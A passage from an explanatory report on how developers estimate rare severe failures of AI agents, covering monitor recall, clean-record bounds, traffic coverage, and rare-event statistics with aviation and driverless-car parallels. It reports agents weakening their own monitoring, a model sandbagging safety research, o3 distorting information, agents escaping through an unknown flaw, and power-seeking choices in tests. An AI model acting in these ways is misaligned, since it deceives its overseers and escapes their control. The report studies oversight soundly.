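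Suppose a monitor finds 40 severe cases in a month of internal agent runs, staff report 20, and ten cases appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the cases that staff reported. If those cases are typical, its recall is about 50%, and its 40 cases are half of a total of 80. In general,

estimated total = (cases found by monitor × cases found by staff) / cases found by both.

The two lists contain 50 different cases, so the estimate implies that both sources missed 30. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. If 8 cases had appeared on both lists instead of 10, the estimated total would be 100, and with 12 it would be 67. If no case appears on both lists, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

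The formula assumes that a case found by one search is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, a deleted database is easy for both the monitor and the staff to detect, while a subtle lie may escape both.

| Kind of case | Actual number | Found by monitor | Found by staff | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Subtle | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

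In each row above the bottom one, the two searches are independent, and the formula gives the correct total of 50. For the bottom row, it gives 80 instead of 100. The obvious cases make the two lists overlap more than they would if every case were equally easy to find, so the formula estimates 30 missed cases when there are actually 50.

Splitting the cases into obvious and subtle would correct the estimate in this example, but the developer would have to estimate the number of subtle cases from only one that both sources found. Splitting can't help with cases that neither source can detect. Another 100 of those would leave the counts in the table's last three columns and the estimate of 80 unchanged.

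Staff who can see the monitor's alerts will report many of the same cases, which makes the estimate of missed cases even lower. The estimate will be too high if the two sources find different kinds of cases. For example, if the monitor mostly finds deception and staff mostly notice broken systems, few cases will appear on both lists. The estimate will also be too high if the developer fails to recognise that an alert and a staff report describe the same event.

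Network records are often a better second source than another language model, as they are in a cascade. But when both sources are more likely to find obvious cases, the estimated total is probably a minimum.

### Comparing monitors

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates.

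A measured recall therefore applies to the model and prompt tested together. Suppose Sol catches 90% of the test cases and Luna catches 70% with the same prompt, but Luna catches 80% with a prompt written for it. Half of the 20-point gap would then come from the prompt. To compare the models fairly, a developer would have to put equal effort into each model's prompt, then test both on cases not used for tuning.

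Tuning and testing a monitor on the same cases makes it look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 cases, and each prompt has a true recall of 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will catch about 90% of the cases by luck. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, so the exaggeration would normally be smaller.

A stronger monitor's advantage may also be smaller on real cases than on synthetic ones, if more capable models are better at recognising synthetic data. Separate results for recorded incidents and synthetic transcripts would help show whether this is happening, although there may be too few recorded incidents to settle it.

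A fair comparison of recall also requires the monitors to have the same false-positive rate, since a monitor can catch more cases by flagging more transcripts. Some measures combine the two rates into one score. For example, the tests OpenAI has released of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning use g-mean², which multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves unflagged.

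This score is nearly the same for some monitors that would perform very differently on rare cases. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.891, while one with 89% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million scores 0.890. In the running example, the monitor with the slightly higher score would catch one more severe case a day but raise a million false alarms instead of 100. For a search of this size, a developer should set the false-positive rate according to how many flags its reviewers can handle and compare the monitors' recall at that rate.

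## What does it show when no serious incident has been seen?

A monitor's recall matters most when the monitor has found nothing serious, because the developer then wants to conclude that nothing serious happened. In March 2026, OpenAI reported such a result for the coding agents its staff use. It had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months, and said it now covered 99.9% of this traffic. The monitor, by then based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, but no real conversation triggered the highest level. It also flagged every case of misbehaviour that employees had reported independently.

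Suppose the record covers 30 million runs and contains no cases. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one in 10 million. This is more than 500 times lower than the bound from the 54,218 simulated coding tasks in GPT-6 Astra's system card, but it still allows up to 100 cases in the next billion runs. A billion runs would take about 14 years at OpenAI's pace in those five months, but less than three years for the service in the running example, which handles a million agent runs a day.

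A record with no serious incidents is strong evidence against high rates. In the running example, one agent run in 20,000 contains a severe case, so 30 million runs would contain about 1,500. If the cases were independent, even a monitor that recognised only one in 500 of them would have about a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

A bound as low as one in 10 million holds only if the monitor recognises every case, the runs are independent, and the agents stay the same. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

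| Change in the assumptions | Upper bound | Cases allowed in the next billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| The monitor recognises half of the cases | 1 in 5 million | 200 |
| The monitor recognises a tenth of the cases | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| Only 3 million of the runs used the current model | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| Severe cases come in bunches of about 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
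| Nobody knows the monitor's recall | None | No limit |

### What counts as serious?

The count of zero depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for its highest level. Its moderate alerts amount to about one in 30,000 runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of sessions, and severe misrepresentation of the agent's success in about the same share. Each rate is about 600 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts.

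The study and OpenAI defined serious incidents differently, so neither count disproves the other. The study's severe cases included agents merging code without authorisation, which another developer might grade as moderate. A claim of no serious incidents therefore means little until the developer explains what would have counted as one.

The monitor could also have graded a serious case as moderate. This is fairly easy to check, because one person spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 moderate alerts would finish in about eight weeks. If that person moved one alert to the highest level, the upper bound would rise from one in 10 million to about one in 6 million. Cases the monitor never flagged are a much bigger problem.

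### Silence from an imperfect monitor

If the monitor recognises a share r of severe cases (its recall), the upper bound is 3/(nr), so a recall of 50% doubles the bound. The developer needs evidence about r to use this formula, and the employees' reports provide some. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught all of them, the 95% lower bound on recall would be 86%.

The monitor flagged every case that employees reported, but gave none of them its highest grade. If those grades were right, the reports test only how well it detects less severe misbehaviour that employees also notice. They provide no direct evidence about its recall on highest-grade cases, of which none have been found.

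OpenAI also said in March that it had not yet detected any real examples of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work). But its monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's later underperformance on safety research, which shows that a lack of detections can be weak evidence that such behaviour is absent.

Seeded cases can supply a better estimate of recall, but the developer has to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate too. One way is to divide the 5% risk of error equally between recall and incidence. Suppose the monitor catches 50 of 50 seeded cases that resemble the severe cases the developer is worried about. With 97.5% confidence, its recall is then at least 0.025^(1/50), or 93%. The developer can put r = 0.93 into

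(1 − pr)ⁿ = 0.025,

which gives an upper bound on p of about one in 7.6 million for 30 million runs. Uncertainty about recall therefore costs the developer very little if it has a good test.

If a monitor's recall has never been tested, its alert count puts no upper bound on the incidence of misbehaviour. An incidence of one in 1,000 with a recall of one in 10,000 would produce an average of three alerts in 30 million runs, the same as an incidence of one in 10 million with perfect recall. According to Diario TI, OpenAI still had not published detection rates for its monitors by late October, so outsiders can't estimate incidence from its alerts.

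The same reasoning applies when a developer says that it has "no evidence" of a problem. Let d be the chance that the search would have found something if the problem existed. If the search never reports a problem that isn't there, finding nothing changes the odds that the problem exists as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − d).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some dangerous tendency. If the search had a 99% chance of revealing the tendency, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If the search had only a 10% chance, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 9.1%.

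Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says that the company had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, and that models then had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could do much harm. A tendency that appears only when there is an opportunity can't be observed before then, so d was probably small for deployed models.

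Tests can give a model opportunities to misbehave that were missing from its traffic. In tests that OpenAI built with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, its o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information 13% of the time. Further training reduced this to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that models might have done better partly because they recognised the tests.

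### Cases that come in bunches

The rule of three assumes that 30 million runs are independent chances to observe a severe case. But a developer may start thousands of runs from the same instructions or on the same code. A flaw in those instructions could then produce many severe cases at once, and without the flaw there might be none.

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview many people from one village, whose answers tend to be alike. They replace the sample size n with an effective sample size:

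n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here, m is the number of runs in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster. Every run counts in full when ρ is 0, and a whole cluster counts as one run when ρ is 1. For rare failures, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second run in a cluster is a severe case if the first one is.

Suppose the 30 million runs form 3,000 clusters of 10,000, and ρ is 0.01. The denominator is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the 30 million runs are equivalent to about 300,000 independent runs. The upper bound rises from one in 10 million to about one in 100,000.

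Counting clusters shows why. Each severe case has about 100 others in its cluster on average, so suppose severe cases come in bunches of 101. If none of the 3,000 clusters contains a bunch, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one bunch per 1,000 clusters. A thousand clusters hold 10 million runs, so up to about one run in 100,000 could be a severe case.

A correlation of 0.01 may be too low for coordinated agents. About 700 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack, so if one agent joined, any other had about a 58% chance of having joined too. If all 30 million runs came in groups of 1,200 with a correlation of 0.58, the upper bound would be about one in 14,000.

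The developer can't estimate ρ from a record with no severe cases, because none of the clusters contains one. The developer could instead estimate it from the 1,000 moderate alerts by checking how many came from the same project or the same instructions. But severe failures may cluster more strongly than moderate ones, especially if they involve agents working together.

The corrections for recall and clustering don't always multiply. If a monitor recognises half of all severe cases and its misses are independent, it will almost certainly recognise at least one in a cluster of 100, so its limited recall hardly matters. If it recognises either all of a cluster or none of it, the bound doubles again, to about one in 50,000. The second assumption seems safer, since cases with the same cause will probably look alike to the monitor.

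### When the model or its tools change

A clean record describes the models and tools that were in use when it was collected. Over five months, a developer may release several models and give its agents new tools. If only 3 million of the 30 million runs used the current model, the upper bound on that model's rate of serious incidents is one in a million. A tool introduced yesterday has almost no record.

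Discarding all the older runs may be too strict, because successive models often behave alike, as they did in OpenAI's deployment study. A developer could instead count each older run as a fraction of a new one. If each of the 27 million older runs counted as a tenth of a new one, the total would be 5.7 million, and the upper bound would be about one in 1.9 million.

But the right fraction is hard to justify. The deployment study compared fairly common kinds of misbehaviour, and severe failures may change more abruptly than these. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the same question for ordinary software and found no convincing way to measure how similar a new product is to an old one.

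Even a change meant to fix a failure can create a new one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, so it seems the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired system for a long time. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A software update about a month earlier had introduced the fault that caused it. The switches' long record before the update was little evidence that the updated software was free of such a fault.

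A change in how people use a model has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. OpenAI's record comes from use by its own employees, so it gives no upper bound on the rate of serious incidents among outside customers, who may assign agents different tasks and permissions.

### Traffic outside the record

The upper bound also applies only to runs that the monitor received. With 99.9% coverage, about 30,000 runs would have gone unmonitored, in addition to the 30 million in the record. OpenAI said that most of the uncovered traffic came from bespoke or local setups, which may carry different risks from ordinary use. The 99.9% figure is for March, and coverage may have been lower earlier in the five months.

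If c is coverage, the incidence across all traffic is

c × incidence in monitored runs + (1 − c) × incidence in unmonitored runs.

If one unmonitored run in 1,000 contained a severe case, the 30,000 unmonitored runs would contain 30 cases, ten times the upper bound for the other 30 million runs. To rule out even three cases among the unmonitored runs with 95% confidence, the developer would have to examine about 19,000 of them.

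In a later outside review of OpenAI's internal agents running on models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5, METR and Redwood Research estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. That estimate covers different models from the March record, so it doesn't show that the earlier figure of 99.9% was wrong. But at 75% coverage, a developer with 30 million monitored runs would have another 10 million unmonitored ones.

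Missing traffic is a worse problem if severe cases are more likely than other runs to be missing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that two agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that neither episode received the highest severity rating. Weakening monitoring can make a run dangerous and also keep it out of the record.

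The developer needs to know what share of severe cases the monitor receives, which can be much lower than the share of all runs it receives. Suppose 30 million runs included 30 severe cases, and 15 of those cases escaped monitoring. Overall coverage would fall by only one part in two million, but half of the severe cases would never reach the monitor. The upper bound would double, just as it does when recall is 50%.

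A developer could look for such gaps by comparing the list of transcripts the monitor received with a separate list of all requests to the model. The second list has to come from a system that agents can't change. The comparison would show that transcripts were missing, but not what had happened in them.

### Why testing could not prove aircraft software safe

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem decades before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they doubt that anyone could show that complex software meets this requirement.

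*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also 1993) calculated how long the necessary tests would take. It used the same detection formula as for transcripts, with p as the chance that a single input makes a program fail.

Suppose a flight control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run a single copy for an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure, or 10,000 copies at the same time for 114 years.

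Fixing faults found during testing doesn't shorten the tests enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew nearly fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less.

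Butler and Finelli extended this pattern to their aircraft target. For one program, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. They assumed, in the method's favour, that the trend would continue far beyond the data.

Safety standards reflect these difficulties. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The aircraft software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss describe good practice rather than setting a numerical limit on software errors.

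Developers of language models have one large advantage over aircraft engineers because they run far more copies of their systems. If monitors read all 100 million daily transcripts in the running example with perfect recall, a single day without a severe case would put an upper bound of about one in 33 million on the rate of severe cases. Butler and Finelli recognised that fast testing could in theory establish extreme reliability for systems that receive few inputs. They calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

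They also warned that testers have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The outputs of language models are even harder to check. Software can check whether a control program calculated the right angle for a wing flap, but deciding whether an agent exceeded its authority may require an investigation.

A larger service also exposes more people to whatever failures remain. If no severe case is found in a day of 100 million transcripts, there could still be three in the next 100 million. If traffic grew tenfold, a day with no cases found would give a bound on the rate that was ten times lower, but the next day would have ten times as many transcripts and could again contain three cases.

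### The driverless car estimate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the argument to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

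That figure assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they caused deaths at the human rate, measuring their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars' injury rate is below the human one.

Robotaxis have since driven much of the mileage. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. This is substantial evidence about serious crashes on those routes. But even if nobody had died, the distance would still be less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required for deaths alone.

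Results for a single city are weaker evidence. Waymo (2026) says that typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Such drivers would have none over that distance about 30% of the time, so a record of no such crashes there would be weak evidence that the cars were safer on this measure. Crashes in which an airbag inflates are more common and so provide better evidence, and Waymo had significantly fewer of those.

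RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many driverless cars were on the roads. AI developers have the same difficulty with failures too rare to show up in pre-release tests, because much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from its use after release.

### Even odds of another clean record

To calculate the chance that the next 30 million runs will also be free of severe cases, a developer needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible incidence before anyone looks at the record. An upper bound alone doesn't give this chance. Littlewood and Strigini used a uniform prior, which treats every incidence as equally likely. They worked with hours of operation, but the result for runs is almost identical.

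Bayes' theorem weights each possible incidence p by the chance that it would have produced the record. For n runs without a severe case, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that another k runs will also contain none is then

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp is 1/(n + 1), this simplifies to

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

With a uniform prior on the incident rate, the chance that a run of clean results will be followed by an equally long one is almost exactly one half. A developer that has seen 30 million clean runs therefore has about a 50% chance that the next 30 million will all be clean. The chance is 97% for the next million runs and only 3% for the next billion.

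A uniform prior seems far too pessimistic. It implies that, before anyone had seen the record, an incidence above 50% was as likely as one below, which nobody believes about severe failures. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that their prior is unrealistic.

A more optimistic prior can give each incidence p a probability proportional to pᵃ⁻¹, with a between 0 and 1. A smaller a puts more weight on low values of p. After n clean runs, the chance that the next k are also clean is approximately (n / (n + k))ᵃ.

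| Prior | Chance that the next 30 million runs are clean | Chance that the next billion runs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1) | 50% | 3% |
| a = 0.5 | 71% | 17% |
| a = 0.1 | 93% | 70% |

These forecasts use the same 30 million runs, so they differ only because their priors differ. The priors matter much more for the next billion runs than for the next 30 million, because the record is weaker evidence about a period much longer than the one it covers.

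Littlewood and Strigini give an example with an even larger gap. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and someone concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting another million hours. In one version of their calculation, that person must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

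### Starting with justified confidence

A developer may have good reasons to expect a low rate of serious incidents before it sees the record, such as tests of the model or restrictions on what its agents can do. Ignoring this evidence would be wrong, but a developer can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate.

Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the developer to state only how confident it is that the incidence is at or below some very low value. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

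Suppose the developer has prior confidence q that the incidence is no higher than p₀, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding value, p₁. After n clean runs, its confidence in the claim is at least

q(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [q(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p₁)ⁿ].

The first term in the denominator covers the possibility that the incidence is as low as the developer expected, and the second covers the possibility that it is higher. In the worst case, all the remaining probability is on an incidence just above p₁, because that is the rate most likely to produce no serious incidents while still making the claim false.

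For example, suppose a developer is 90% confident that no more than one run in a billion contains a severe case, and then sees 30 million clean runs. The formula gives at least 99.4% confidence that the incidence is no higher than one in 10 million. Alternatively, the developer can keep its confidence at 95% and claim a lower rate. The table shows the lowest such rate for different levels of prior confidence.

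| Prior confidence in a rate of 1 in a billion or lower | Rate the developer can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 6 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10 million |
| 80% | 1 in 19 million |
| 90% | 1 in 39 million |
| 94% | 1 in 135 million |

At 50% prior confidence, the result is about the same as the rule of three. Prior confidence of 90% makes the claim almost four times as strong, so good prior evidence is worth having. But the last row depends mostly on the prior. A developer that began with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a billion could make that claim without examining any runs.

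The method also limits how much a clean record can raise confidence. If p₁ is set equal to p₀, the formula returns q, the confidence the developer started with. No number of clean runs raises the guaranteed confidence in a rate of one in a billion or lower, because the remaining doubt could concern a rate only slightly higher, which the record could hardly distinguish from one in a billion. To raise that confidence, the developer would have to justify some confidence in an even lower rate.

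Imperfect recall weakens these claims too. If the monitor detects a share r of severe cases, the developer should replace p₀ and p₁ in the formula with p₀r and p₁r. At 50% recall, a developer with 90% prior confidence can support a claim of about one in 20 million instead of one in 39 million. If the monitor can't detect the failure at all, the clean record leaves the developer's confidence at 90%.

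### Where could the prior confidence come from?

A developer might point to its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of building software that has succeeded every time so far. If it has succeeded n times and the developer starts with a uniform prior on its chance of success, the probability that it will succeed again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After five successful models, the formula gives an 86% chance that the next one will succeed. It assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is less plausible when the new model is much more capable. It also assumes that the earlier models really succeeded. If success means an incidence below one in a billion, the developer would first need evidence that all five earlier models had achieved it, which would be as hard to obtain as the same evidence for the new model.

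Tests before release can supply other evidence, but the developer must not count the same evidence twice. If its 90% confidence already reflects the absence of incidents during internal use, it can't enter those runs into the formula as well. It should also choose q before seeing the record, since a clean record makes a high value seem more reasonable.

Restrictions on what an agent can do may provide a stronger basis for confidence than the absence of observed incidents. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating safety-critical functions into simple parts that engineers can analyse. An agent without credentials for a database can delete it only if the permission system fails or the agent obtains credentials some other way. Engineers can examine a small permission system much more thoroughly than they can a language model.

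However, this kind of evidence covers only the harms the barrier prevents. A permission system can stop an agent from deleting a database but not from misleading its user. The barrier also has to withstand attempts to get round it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, an operator may never assume that safety-critical software will fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If one agent run in 1,000 tried to get past a barrier with that failure rate, 30 million runs would contain 30,000 attempts, and about three would succeed.

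## Can rates too low to observe be estimated?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, including responses nobody has seen it give. It computes a probability for each token as it writes, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of one half, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million. A developer would need to sample about a million responses to see the sentence, but can calculate its probability by running the model over it once.

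That shortcut covers only one exact sentence. A behaviour such as deceiving the user can take far more forms than anyone could list, so a developer has to estimate their combined probability. The chance of misbehaviour also differs between prompts. If p(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves when it receives prompt x, then

incidence = average of p(x) over all the prompts in the traffic.

An incidence of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing misbehaviour. A developer could then learn the incidence by studying responses to a single prompt. But it could also mean that one prompt in a million causes misbehaviour every time. The developer would then learn nothing about the incidence from responses to an ordinary prompt, and would have to find the dangerous prompts and estimate how often users send them.

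### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues call p(x) the elicitation probability of prompt x. Their method measures it for a small set of test prompts, then forecasts how high it will be for the riskiest prompts in the much larger set that arrives after release.

Most of their tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes only one run of the model per prompt.

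The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme-value theory, which statisticians also use to predict record floods, shows that the highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which high scores become rarer at a steady exponential rate:

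ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

which corresponds to an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest prompt falls by a third.

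| Rarity of the prompt | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Among 100,000 prompts, the riskiest would typically have about a 1.7% chance of producing the harmful response. Many other prompts have smaller chances, which bring the probability of at least one harmful response to about 12%. The average chance across all prompts is about 1.3 in a million. If the developer had instead sampled one response from each of the 1,000 test prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful responses.

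### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors, so a factor of 20 means a typical forecast was 20 times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Error, line through the highest scores | Error, bell curve |
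|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability (misuse) | Factor of 50 | Factor of 240 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability (misuse) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (misuse) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error across all settings was much larger, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but they grew as the forecasts extended to more prompts.

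The last row of the table concerns misbehaviour by the model. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, which instruct a model how to do a particular job, and gave Claude multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In tests where no system prompt had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were wrong by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on 0.18 for the bell curve. A model that picks a misaligned answer in a multiple-choice test may not act the same way when it has tools.

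Measuring a whole behaviour takes much more computation than measuring one sentence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each response contained a key word. In three-quarters of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But 100 responses can't reliably measure an elicitation probability much below 1%.

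### If the tail changes shape

The forecast assumes that the line continues beyond the test data. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the phrase, so the ten highest scores would be the same. The forecast would still be 1.3 per million, but the true incidence would be about 2.3 per million. If the phrase became ten times as common, the true incidence would rise to about 11 per million without any change in the forecast.

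Even if the tail keeps its shape, the slope depends on a few prompts. In the worked example, only one test prompt marks the 1-in-1,000 level. If its elicitation probability had been 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have been 6% instead of 1.7%. A developer that used 1,000 prompts to forecast a day of 100 million would extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, beyond the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

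The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast, whereas real users may change what they ask. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the fit as traffic arrives. The forecast would then not have to extrapolate as far, and the updates would help the developer notice gradual changes in traffic.

### Rare inputs to very small models

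In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one, two or four layers. Each model always chose its highest-scoring token, so its output depended only on the input, not on chance. The researchers specified exactly how to generate the inputs, then estimated how often a particular token would score highest. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

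One group of methods used importance sampling, which involved searching for inputs that produced the chosen token and weighting each one by how likely it was to occur. The other group, activation extrapolation, used activations from ordinary inputs. One such method splits each list of activations into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. Running the model on 10,000 inputs therefore yields 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did.

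Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling worked best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that in this comparison the search often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which counts as an infinite error on the scoring scale. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer can't do when the true rate is unknown.

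Activation extrapolation avoids estimates of zero, but it assumes that the two parts of the activations vary independently. When they don't, it tends to overestimate the rates of rare tokens. Parulekar and Liu propose a different search through the activations, which had smaller errors in the one- and four-layer models and about the same error in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, activation extrapolation could score better because it mostly overestimated. A developer worried about missed failures might therefore prefer it.

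*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its outputs. Its example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples from earlier traffic would not show the misbehaviour, and a line fitted to their elicitation probabilities would not predict it. Examining the internals might reveal that the model responds to the date, but experiments on networks of up to four layers are weak evidence that anyone could find this in a large model.

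### Reaching a rare event in steps

A developer can also divide a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose it can score how close each response is to a failure. It generates 1,000 responses, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and makes small random changes to them until it has 1,000 responses that all score at least that high. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If six rounds reach the failure, the estimated probability is

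0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million.

This method, called subset simulation or multilevel splitting, takes about 6,000 responses. Under ideal conditions, its relative standard error would be about 23%, and random sampling would need more than 18 million responses to match that. The real error is larger because the changed responses resemble the ones they came from. Parulekar and Liu's search is based on the same method.

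*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to prompts with a method called RARETRAP. The method uses the token embeddings of a second language model to turn a random list of numbers into a prompt. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts. The target model always outputs its most likely token, so each prompt has one fixed response. The developer needs to see only that response, so the method also works on models whose internals are private.

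The researchers tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often responses became extremely long and, for the open-weight models, extremely repetitive. Some estimates used only 200 responses, so they must be rough. If each round has 100 prompts and keeps ten, every round adds a relative error of about 30%.

RARETRAP's prompts are artificial, and its estimates changed substantially when a different model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Length is also unusually easy to score, because a 5,000-token response is clearly closer to 10,000 tokens than a 50-token response is.

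Many serious failures have no such obvious score. *SCARCE* tries to learn one from examples, using a model's internal representations to measure how close a case is to known failures. On a standard set of handwritten digits, where the researchers could check the true error rate, its estimates were 400 to 500 times as accurate as those of ordinary subset simulation.

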